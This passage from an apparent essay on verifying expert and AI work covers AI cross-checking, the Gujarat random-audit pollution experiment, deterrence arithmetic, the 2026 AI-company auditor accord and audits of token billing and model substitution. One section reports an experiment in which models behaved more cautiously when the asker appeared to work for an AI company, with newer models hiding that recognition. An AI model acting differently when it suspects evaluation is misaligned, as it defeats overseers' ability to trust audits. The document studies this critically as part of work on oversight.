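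Some British business leaders already use one AI to check another, according to a survey reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026). Of all the leaders surveyed, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. The survey does not show how many of these errors a second model had approved.

Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. It doesn't show which one, but it shows which items a human expert should check first. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. The judges disagreed on 681 items, which included about 251 of those errors. An expert who examined only the disputed items could have corrected 90% of the panel's errors, while the same number of items chosen at random would have contained about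 68%. The expert would still have had to examine most of the items, because these judges disagreed so often. Better models and clearer questions would reduce the number of disputes.

Council suits this use because it shows the user where the reports diverge. Critique would do so only if it also listed the claims the reviewer had changed. If two chatbots disagree about the biopsy, the woman with the lump has a reason to see a doctor, but their agreement on waiting would be a weaker reason to stay at home.

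The remaining 29 errors in Kohli's test were among the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed. An expert would have to read about 11 of those items to find one error, compared with fewer than three of the disputed items. Ranking the agreed items by the models' confidence can make this search more efficient. Gorbett and colleagues found that 10% of the claims both models accepted were false, but the share rose to 23% in the tenth of those claims where their probes had the lowest confidence. They also trained a detector on known shared errors, but it worked much less well on unfamiliar datasets. Ranking by confidence will not bring up errors that both models make with high confidence, so an expert still has to check some of the confidently agreed answers.

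## Random audits: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

In a random audit, an expert examines a randomly chosen sample of a supplier's outputs, so the supplier cannot tell which ones are safe to neglect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with random audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. These audits checked the work of other auditors, whom factories paid to measure their pollution and who often invented the figures.

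### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, and a reputation for leniency brought in new ones.

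The system had safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Because the regulator did not act on the audits, factory owners went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

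### What the experiment changed

The sample included all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. A randomly chosen 240 stayed under the old system. The researchers and the regulator changed the 2009 and 2010 rules for the other 233.

Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report showed. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but got no notice of the visits. In the second year, their pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the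 least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for airborne dust, where auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit and the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. A figure just under the limit probably attracted little attention, and auditors could make one up at no cost.

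Across all pollutants, the readings compare as follows:

| | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Random auditor, central pay, re-measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

False reports of compliance thus fell by 23.4 percentage points, or about 81%. The improvement looks even larger when measured as a share of the readings above the limit, all of which a checker should reject. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were above the limit and auditors passed roughly two thirds of those, while under the new one they passed about one in seven. Both shares are minimum estimates, because any compliant readings that auditors mistakenly reported as violations would partly offset the violations they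 concealed.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These same firms reported more violations at the plants that did not pay them, so the new system did more than attract more honest firms.

The factories responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction across air and water combined, but nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The average also partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The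 share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up had been far above it and mostly stayed above it.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central pay, re-measurement or the accuracy bonus had the largest effect, because each plant got all of them or none. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. Without re-measurement, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win clients. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors with too little money to do the work.

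The evidence on the bonus is weaker because nobody randomised its timing. Reported pollution under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The other plants' reports showed no such jump, but another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

The bonus was also too small to explain the honesty by itself. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making them up. Falling from the top pay band to the bottom one cost only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about that year's fee would have cheated even if the colleges were certain to notice. Auditors had also become more truthful in the first year, when the rules specified no penalty. They presumably feared losing their certificates or some of the next year's assignments.

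After the study, Gujarat adopted a permanent version of the scheme. According to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors at random since 2015, and plants have paid a fixed price. India's national rules of 2025 follow this example less closely. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial links to a project. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), factories can still hire auditors themselves, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. A state that adopts only part of the package has no evidence that it will get the 81%.

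### When honesty pays

Suppose that cheating on one output gains the supplier an amount *G*. An auditor examines the output with probability *p*, recognises the cheating with probability *d*, and the supplier then pays a penalty *F*. On average, cheating is worth *G* − *p* × *d* × *F*, and honesty is worth nothing extra. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating when

*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*

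With a 5% audit rate and a 60% detection rate, cheating is caught 3% of the time. If cheating gains 10, the penalty needed to deter it is at least 10 / 0.03, or about 333.

| Audit rate | Detection rate | Penalty needed if cheating gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1,667 |
| 5% | 60% | 333 |
| 5% | 90% | 222 |
| 20% | 60% | 83 |
| 100% | 60% | 17 |

Audits cost money, while penalties mostly transfer it, so the cheapest policy in theory is to audit very rarely and impose ruinous penalties. In practice, a contract may limit the seller's liability to the price paid, a court may refuse to impose a fine 33 times the gain, and a bankrupt company pays nothing more. If the penalty cannot exceed 100, the audit rate in this example has to rise from 5% to about 17%. If it cannot exceed 15, even auditing every output will not deter cheating, because the expected penalty is only 9. The auditor would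 then have to get better at detecting cheating, or the gain from cheating would have to shrink.

The Gujarat reform paid auditors centrally and assigned them to plants at random, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more business. Re-measurement created a real chance that inaccurate reports would be exposed, and auditors who filed them stood to miss a bonus and feared losing assignments.

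The factories' behaviour also fits the condition. Better audits made violations of all sizes more likely to be found, but the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst ones. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the actions that followed were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because for a plant slightly above the limit, an accurate report still cost less than new equipment.

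### Deterring is not measuring

Audits also measure how often a supplier's work is wrong, but a sample that is good for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other. If a share *q* of all outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs contain no error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 300 audits find no errors is about 5%, so 300 clean audits give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits, so it takes about 3,000 clean audits to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. At twenty minutes each, 30,000 audits would take an expert 10,000 hours.

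This arithmetic holds only if the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices 60% of them needs 500 clean audits to reach the 1% limit, and 50,000 to reach 1 in 10,000.

The total number of outputs hardly affects how precisely audits measure the error rate. Three hundred clean audits give the same upper limit whether the model has answered a hundred thousand questions or a hundred million. But when the penalty applies to each output separately, deterrence depends on the share of outputs the auditor examines. If the auditor examines 300 of a million answers, each answer has a 0.03% chance of being examined, and with 60% detection and a gain of 10 from cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 55,000. In a small firm that produces 200 documents a year, ten audits cover 5% of them, so a penalty of about 333 would deter cheating. Even if all ten audits were clean, the error rate could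 still be as high as 26%.

Deterrence also does not prevent errors caused by incompetence. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to take a water sample, but when a model errs because it lacks the ability to answer correctly, the audit is useful because it measures the error rate. Users can then decide when not to rely on the model, and developers can see what to fix.

An overall error rate may miss the errors that matter most. If one medical question in 1,000 concerns a lump under the arm, there is a 74% chance that 300 random audits will include no such question. An auditor can sample dangerous topics more heavily and correct the overall figure for this, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research non-profit Transluce, similarly doubts that reviewing random conversations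 reveals new problems before they occur.

### Who would be deterred

The company that runs a model is the most obvious target for audits, since it has money to lose. Unlike a mechanic, who can decide car by car whether to cheat, a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model probably does so for many thousands of answers, which gives an auditor many chances to notice. Even if the provider did this for only one answer in 100 and the auditor recognised only 60% of the substitutions, 500 random audits would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. Audits of token counts likewise accumulate statistical evidence over many bills.

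The penalty, however, has to match the provider's total gain from substitution. A provider that saves one cent on each of 100 million answers gains $1 million, so having to refund only the few answers in which the auditor found a substitution would not deter it.

A professional who passes on AI work, such as a lawyer who files a drafted contract, is closer to the Gujarat auditor. She may be tempted to skip the checking. If skipping it saves her $100 of time per document, and a professional body audits 5% of documents and detects 60% of the unchecked ones it audits, the penalty must be about $3,300 to offset the saving. That is low enough to enforce, and a lawyer could also lose her licence. It is hard to prove that she skipped the check, however, because lawyers who check still miss some errors, and an unchecked draft may be correct.

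Audits can influence the model itself only through training. Suppose a convincing wrong answer earns 10 more points of reward than an honest "I don't know". If auditors examine 5% of training answers and recognise 60% of the wrong ones, the deduction must again be about 333 points for the two answers to earn the same reward on average. No court or bankruptcy limits this penalty, because the developer can deduct as many points as it likes. But rare, very large deductions make training erratic, so a developer may prefer to audit more answers and deduct less.

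### Audits that the supplier can see coming

Factories in Gujarat knew the dates of the ordinary audit visits, so they could have switched on their filters or turned down their boilers for the day. The colleges therefore visited unannounced. Even a large penalty doesn't deter a supplier from cheating on outputs it knows won't be checked.

Knowing even some of the outputs that will be audited also helps a supplier cheat. Suppose an auditor will examine five of 100 outputs, and the supplier can recognise four of the five. It does those four properly and cheats on the other 96. Each of the 96 has only about a 1% chance of being examined, so the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 333 to 1,600.

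AI auditors face this problem in two ways. A provider could recognise an auditor's account, or a well-known set of test questions, and send those requests to its best model. The model may also behave differently without being instructed to. Krywko describes an experiment, reported by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but when the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

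An auditor can avoid much of this by drawing the sample from ordinary conversations after the model has answered. By then it is too late to improve the answer, provided that the company cannot alter the record. This is easier with AI outputs than with pollution, because a log preserves the exact answer the user received, while the colleges had to measure new smoke several days later. But users would have to agree to let strangers read their medical or legal questions. The log also contains only what the user typed, so an auditor who reads the conversation about the lump can judge whether the advice was reasonable given the description, but cannot examine the lump itself.

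### When the auditor is unsure too

Duflo and colleagues could treat the colleges' readings as the truth because the colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same technology. But a doctor who audits a chatbot's advice gives an opinion, much like the second surgeons in the American programmes, and will sometimes judge good advice to be wrong.

Wrong accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty costly as well. If an auditor condemns a share *f* of honest outputs, honest suppliers lose *p* × *f* × *F* on average, and the condition becomes

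*p* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *G*

In the example with a 5% audit rate and 60% detection, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the penalty needed to deter cheating from 333 to 400, and honest suppliers lose an average of 2 per output. A poor auditor, who condemns 50% of dishonest outputs and 30% of honest ones, would require a penalty of 1,000. Honest suppliers would then lose an average of 15 per output, more than the 10 that cheating gains, and many would rather leave the market. Auditing more often does not reduce this loss. If the poor auditor examined every output, the penalty could fall to 50, but honest suppliers would still lose 15 per output.

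Auditors' mistakes also make error rates harder to measure. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the auditor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The audit will flag 12.5% of all answers. Someone who knows both rates can calculate the true 5%, but someone who believes the auditor flags only 8% of right answers will estimate nearly 9%. Very low error rates are impossible to measure this way. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, 30,000 audits would catch about two wrong answers and raise 3,000 false alarms.

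Any such scheme therefore depends heavily on how often doctors and lawyers notice AI errors. A sensible compromise would be to penalize only errors that a record can confirm, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist or recommending a dose above the maximum on the drug's label. Experts' opinions on other points could still be used to estimate an error rate, preferably with several experts judging each answer separately.

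### Who chooses the auditors of AI companies

Six American companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), will soon have outside auditors too. They signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge remains voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

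The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks these auditors to assess whether each company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The auditors will not examine individual answers to users, so a company could pass the audit even if its chatbot gives poor advice about lumps.

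The arrangement resembles Gujarat before the reform in how auditors are chosen and paid. Each company hires its own auditor, and the published commitments don't include random assignment, a common fund, or re-examination of the auditors' work. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. In Gujarat they went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity, and even then only the worst polluters responded. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", though its text allows for the steps to become law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

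The companies' auditors might behave better than the Gujarat firms did, since far more people will be watching them. Duflo and colleagues accept that an auditor's reputation matters more in a market with few firms, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

To copy the reform, the six companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a random part of each audit. Some details would have to change. Auditors need time to learn how a company works, so it would make sense to assign each one for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. Qualified people are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role.

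Repeating the auditors' work would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI. Two teams that measure dust against a fixed legal limit should get similar results. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what makes an AI audit rigorous, so if two teams disagreed about a company's controls, nobody could tell which had done the job badly. The companies have promised to write their own minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

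In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed going further by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove confidential or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo objects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat results offer some reassurance, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while the evaluators would work inside the company.

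## Audits of what AI providers bill and serve

The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire will examine safety controls, not customers' invoices. An invoice should be easier to audit than a safety programme because it lists a quantity and a model name, and each is either right or wrong. But customers can seldom check the quantity or the model themselves.

### What a token is

A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments and single characters. Businesses that connect their software to a model usually pay a fixed price per token. Different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. For example, "Morocco" may be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"). A provider that reports three tokens instead of one charges three times as much for the same word.

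*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proposes charging per character instead of per token to remove the provider's motive to overcharge, since customers can count characters themselves. It also shows how a provider could switch without lowering its average profit margin.

Pricing by the character does not help with text the customer never sees. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the customer sees at most a summary of that reasoning. The hidden tokens "are billed as output tokens", according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), and Google has a similar rule. Generating these tokens costs money, so charging for them is reasonable, but the customer has to trust the provider's count. A provider could overstate it. It could also add repeated or random text to the reasoning, as *CoIn* (2025) points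 out, and an auditor who only counted tokens would not detect this.

A provider that secretly answers with a cheaper model, by contrast, can leave the customer undertreated. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the substitute may also be a copy of the advertised model, compressed by storing its numbers less precisely.

### What is known about actual conduct

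Although providers have these incentives, the cases documented at the large ones so far look like mistakes. In the forum thread *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), Google staff confirmed that a bug had overcharged some customers between 7 and 14 April.

The auditing start-up Vaudit reviewed $34 million of AI invoices from 60 companies and flagged about $1.7 million, or 5%, as overbilled. Anthropic and OpenAI denied that billing errors were occurring, according to Outlook Business, but providers refunded about 80% of the disputed fees. Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026) says that it recounts tokens from the customer's logs, using the provider's rules for splitting text. It attributes the largest share of the errors to requests that went to a different model from the one billed. Vaudit sells these audits, so it gains from finding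 errors. The refunds suggest that many of the errors were real, but they do not show intent. A customer's logs cannot contain the model's hidden reasoning, so a recount leaves out what may be the largest part of the bill.

The evidence of substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. They sent each of 24 model offerings questions designed to reveal which model was answering, and 11 failed. In a controlled trial, the same method wrongly flagged honest offerings 3% of the time, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures at most.

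Cost-cutting doesn't explain all eleven cases, however. In four, the answers resembled a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. Cost-cutting is a more plausible explanation for others, including a supposed GPT-4o-mini that resembled the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues say that such a match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the operator intended.

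### An audit that can stop at any time

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for detecting providers that report inflated token counts for visible text. The test checks whether a provider's counts are too high on average. A single count that is higher than a recount using the provider's splitting rules doesn't prove that the provider lied, because a model sometimes does produce more tokens than those rules would give, such as "Mor", "oc", "co" for "Morocco".

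The auditor sends the provider prompts drawn at random from a fixed collection and receives each reply with its reported token count. For each reply, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would have used, on average, to write exactly that text. The auditor does this by running the model again and blocking every token that would depart from the text. About seven such runs, weighted by how likely the unrestricted model was to produce each token sequence and corrected for the small number of runs, give an estimate that is correct on average. The evidence from reply *i*, written *E*ᵢ, is the reported count minus this estimate.

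The auditor then combines the evidence as if betting against the provider's honesty. The purse *M* starts at 1, and after each reply it becomes

*M*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λ*E*ᵢ)

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero, the bets are fair, and the purse has no tendency to grow. The auditor accuses the provider once the purse exceeds 20.

An honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever being accused. Suppose many auditors each start with $1, bet against an honest provider, and stop and accuse it if they reach $20. If more than one in 20 auditors reached $20, they would together hold more than all the auditors started with. That is impossible in a fair game where nobody can go into debt.

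The 5% limit covers the whole audit, however long it runs, so the auditor can check the purse after every reply and stop at any point. An ordinary statistical test's error rate holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who ran an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stopped at the first positive result, would accuse about 19% of honest providers.

How quickly the purse grows depends on how much the provider cheats. With λ at 0.07, the value used for one of the models, and no random variation, the arithmetic is as follows:

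| Extra tokens reported | Growth of the purse per reply | Replies until it exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in every reply | 21% | 16 |
| 2 in every reply | 14% | 23 |
| 1 in every reply | 7% | 45 |
| 1 in every tenth reply | about 0.7% | 450 |

Larger bets would speed up the audit, but a single honest reply with a reported count well below the estimate could then put the auditor in debt, and the 5% limit would no longer hold. Artola Velasco and colleagues set λ from 400 honest replies for each model. The value of 0.07 implies that the reported count in the worst of these was about 13 tokens below the estimate, so any one reply is very noisy evidence.

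They tested the method on simulated providers running three small open models. Some of the dishonest providers split one, two or three tokens at random in each reply. Others reported a longer count only when the model might plausibly have chosen every token in the longer version. The audit caught both groups after fewer than about 70 replies, though detection time varied more for the second group. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits per model, each of up to 100 replies. By the rule of three from the previous section, 450 audits without a false alarm put the false-alarm rate below about 0.7% for audits of that length.

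According to the paper, the audit will also always catch a dishonest provider eventually, but this guarantee is less useful than it sounds. One version requires the auditor to keep shrinking the bets, and an auditor who starts at 0.07 would then need more than a quintillion replies to detect one extra token per reply. With constant bets, as in the experiments, the audit detects large overcharges quickly, but noise can hide small ones. A purse that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends up 1% smaller, and the gains from a tiny overcharge may not make up for such losses. Customers would not notice one extra token in every tenth reply, but a provider would earn some money from it over billions of replies.

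### What the auditor has to be given

Besides the reported tokens, the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are how likely the model is to choose each possible token at each step. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute them for an open model. For a closed model, they have to come from the provider, either directly or through supervised access, and the audit assumes they are correct. They need not be exact, since the audit still worked when the provider ran a compressed copy of the model and the auditor used probabilities from the original.

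The provider also reports the tokens, but the audit tests that report, so a false one counts against the provider. The auditor cannot check the probabilities in the same way, because it has nothing independent to compare them with. The reliability of an audit of a closed model therefore depends on the auditor's access to the model. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems once other means of checking have failed. Ordinary billing disputes may not meet that condition.

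The method also assumes that the provider changes only how it splits the text, not the text itself. It can work even if the provider knows about the audit, because the auditor can use token reports that customers saved earlier. The experimental results may not carry over to real services, because the models were told to answer briefly. Longer replies would probably make honest counts vary more, which would force the auditor to make smaller bets. Nobody has yet reported using the test on a commercial provider.

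It cannot check hidden reasoning, because the auditor needs the reasoning text to retrace it. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers commit in advance to a particular model and then prove, for a random sample of requests, that this model did the work they billed, without revealing the model. In one example, if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor recognises only 1% of those, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider. The scheme uses around 1% of the provider's capacity and requires its cooperation. A related scheme in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses signed receipts to follow requests through intermediaries, but its guarantee covers only calls that left an authenticated record.

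Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that the model generated the tokens. A provider could still overtreat users by setting its model to reason for longer than the question needs and billing honestly for every token.

### Checking which model answered

The simplest way to detect a substitute is to look for another model's style in the replies, but this fails when the substitute is a compressed copy of the original model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish full models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

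Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which they rarely document, and this makes cheating harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, separates these differences from cheating. The auditor runs the advertised model and measures how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. An unusual setting makes all the replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor adjusts for the shift they share. If a substitute model answers only some requests, some replies still look odd after this adjustment. The auditor counts them and compares the total with the counts from 16 to 19 honest configurations.

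An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in fees. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services offering two open models. The researchers also simulated a provider that secretly sends 10% of requests to another model. The audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 such tests, and the median detection rate was 99%.

The audit did worst at detecting a close relative of the advertised model. When the previous release, as served on its developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests under ordinary settings, the audit never detected the substitution. When it answered 25%, the audit detected it 7% of the time. The method also counts some compressed copies as legitimate, and it needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. Unlike the token audit, it has a false-alarm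 rate that applies to each round separately. If a regulator ran monthly audits of the service that had the 6.9% false-alarm rate, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be about 58%.

A provider can also have a model do less work without changing the model, and a test of the model's identity would not detect this. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. This was one of three changes that led to a wave of complaints about quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company never intentionally degrades its models and has resolved all three issues.

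### The right model and the wrong answer

At best, these audits establish that the provider delivered the service the customer paid for. This is verifiability, which on its own did little for buyers in the laboratory markets. The audits also do not establish whether an answer is right. The advice to wait six weeks could be a mistake even if the woman with the lump had proof that the advertised model wrote it and that her bill was accurate.

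Zhang and colleagues' results show that checking which model a provider serves is different from checking whether its answers are correct. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, so even customers served the genuine model received a wrong answer to about one question in six. Through the three resellers, accuracy fell to about 37%, although the identity check matched all three to the advertised model. The supposed GPT-4o-mini failed that check, but the small model it resembled scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.6% for the real one, so a customer with similar questions might have been cheated with little loss of accuracy.

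## Reputation: ratings of repair shops and of chatbots

Each second opinion or audit costs money. Reputation is cheaper because it relies on what earlier customers noticed anyway. A seller who treats a customer badly may lose that customer's next job and the jobs of everyone the customer warns.

The condition for this to keep a seller honest resembles the one for random audits. Let *G* again be the gain from cheating once, and *V* the value of the future business the seller could lose. If a share *s* of cheated customers turn away, and so do a share *f* of honestly treated ones, honesty pays when

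(*s* − *f*) × *V* ≥ *G*

Suppose a seller gains $100 by cheating a customer whose future business is worth $500. If 60% of cheated customers leave and 10% of the others do, cheating costs the seller $250 in future business on average, which is more than he gains. If only 15% of cheated customers leave, it costs him $25, and the future business would have to be worth $2,000 to offset the gain.

The seller therefore needs future profits that he would lose by cheating. In Klein and Leffler's classic account, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), customers pay more than the work costs, and the fear of losing that margin keeps the seller honest. He must also keep the same name, or he can cheat and start again under another. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) point out that internet sellers, unlike corner shops, can build a reputation quickly, intending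 to exploit it by cheating customers later.

With credence goods, the main difficulty is the gap between *s* and *f*. A driver cannot tell that a mechanic replaced her brake shoes too early, so she is about as likely to come back as a driver who needed new shoes. Customers can rate only what they see, such as the wait, the manners of the staff and whether the car runs.

A firm can even lose business by reporting accurately. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, a study of vehicle emission tests in California, found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The more a tester values future business, the more reason he has to be lenient. The auditors in Gujarat also won clients by being lenient.

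### Loose memory modules in German repair shops

In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether online information helps customers of computer-repair shops. They bought identical refurbished laptops worth about €540 each and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, as can happen when a laptop is dropped. The laptop then beeps and will not start. A technician sees the problem on opening the case and can fix it without new parts, so the study measures honesty much more than skill.

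The first wave covered 119 shops in five cities in 2015 and 2016. Each shop received an email about the laptop, and then an undercover customer who did not know the study's purpose dropped it off. Some emails included a guess based on a website that explains the beeps. The site lists the memory as the first possible cause and the main board as the second. Other emails gave a price limit suited to one of the two faults.

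| What the email added | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 |
| A correct guess (memory) | €45 |
| A limit of €50 | €47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 |
| A limit of €200 | €87 |

The correct guess and the low limit made no significant difference, and about a third of the shops that received the low limit charged more than €50 anyway. The wrong guess and the high limit raised the price significantly. Shops that received one of those two claimed unnecessary work in 10 of 46 cases, compared with 5 of 71 for the rest. A customer who mentions a guess that is as likely to be wrong as right would pay about €18 more on average than one who says nothing, even leaving out the €450 bill. Since she cannot tell which guess is right, mentioning her own research leaves her worse off on average.

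Ratings were more useful. After the first wave, Kerschbamer and colleagues looked up the shops on Yelp and Google and found that those with more bad reviews had charged more. In 2017, they tested whether ratings predicted prices at the 58 shops in Berlin with at least three reviews. All 58 repaired the laptop. The better-rated half charged €43.48 on average, and the worse-rated half charged €59.52.

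That difference is barely statistically significant in a one-sided test, but it agrees with the first wave. The study shows that ratings help customers choose a shop, but because the ratings were not assigned at random, it does not show that the prospect of being rated makes shops more honest. There is little evidence for such an effect. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite undercover visits to car mechanics in which concern for reputation made hardly any difference, and a laboratory market in which publishing experts' past behaviour did not necessarily reduce fraud.

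### Why the ratings carried information

Reviewers could not have known whether a repair was necessary. Two research assistants each coded around 3,000 reviews and found that 36% praised friendliness, 33% praised competence, 26% called the shop cheap and 4% called it expensive. Unfriendliness and failed repairs affected star ratings the most, and price mattered less.

The most likely explanation is that shops that behave well where customers can see also tend to behave well where they can't. Suppose half of all shops are honest, and that 80% of honest shops are friendly but only 50% of dishonest ones are. A friendly shop then has a 62% chance of being honest, compared with 50% for a shop picked at random. This advantage would disappear if dishonest shops trained their staff to be just as friendly. Chatbots are already polite to everyone, so users cannot tell a careful chatbot from a careless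 one by its manners.

Sellers can also manufacture praise. Yelp's software recommends the reviews it rates as reliable and sets the others aside. It recommended only 23% of the reviews of the Berlin shops. Of these, 54% gave five stars, compared with 76% of the rest. In a regression, shops with three recommended positive reviews had an estimated price about €12 lower than shops with one. For positive reviews that Yelp did not recommend, the same difference in number was associated with a price about €10 higher. The regression had nine variables and only 58 shops, so the exact amounts are uncertain. But a customer who trusted all praise equally could have ended up at the more expensive shops.

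### When an honest expert has to look honest

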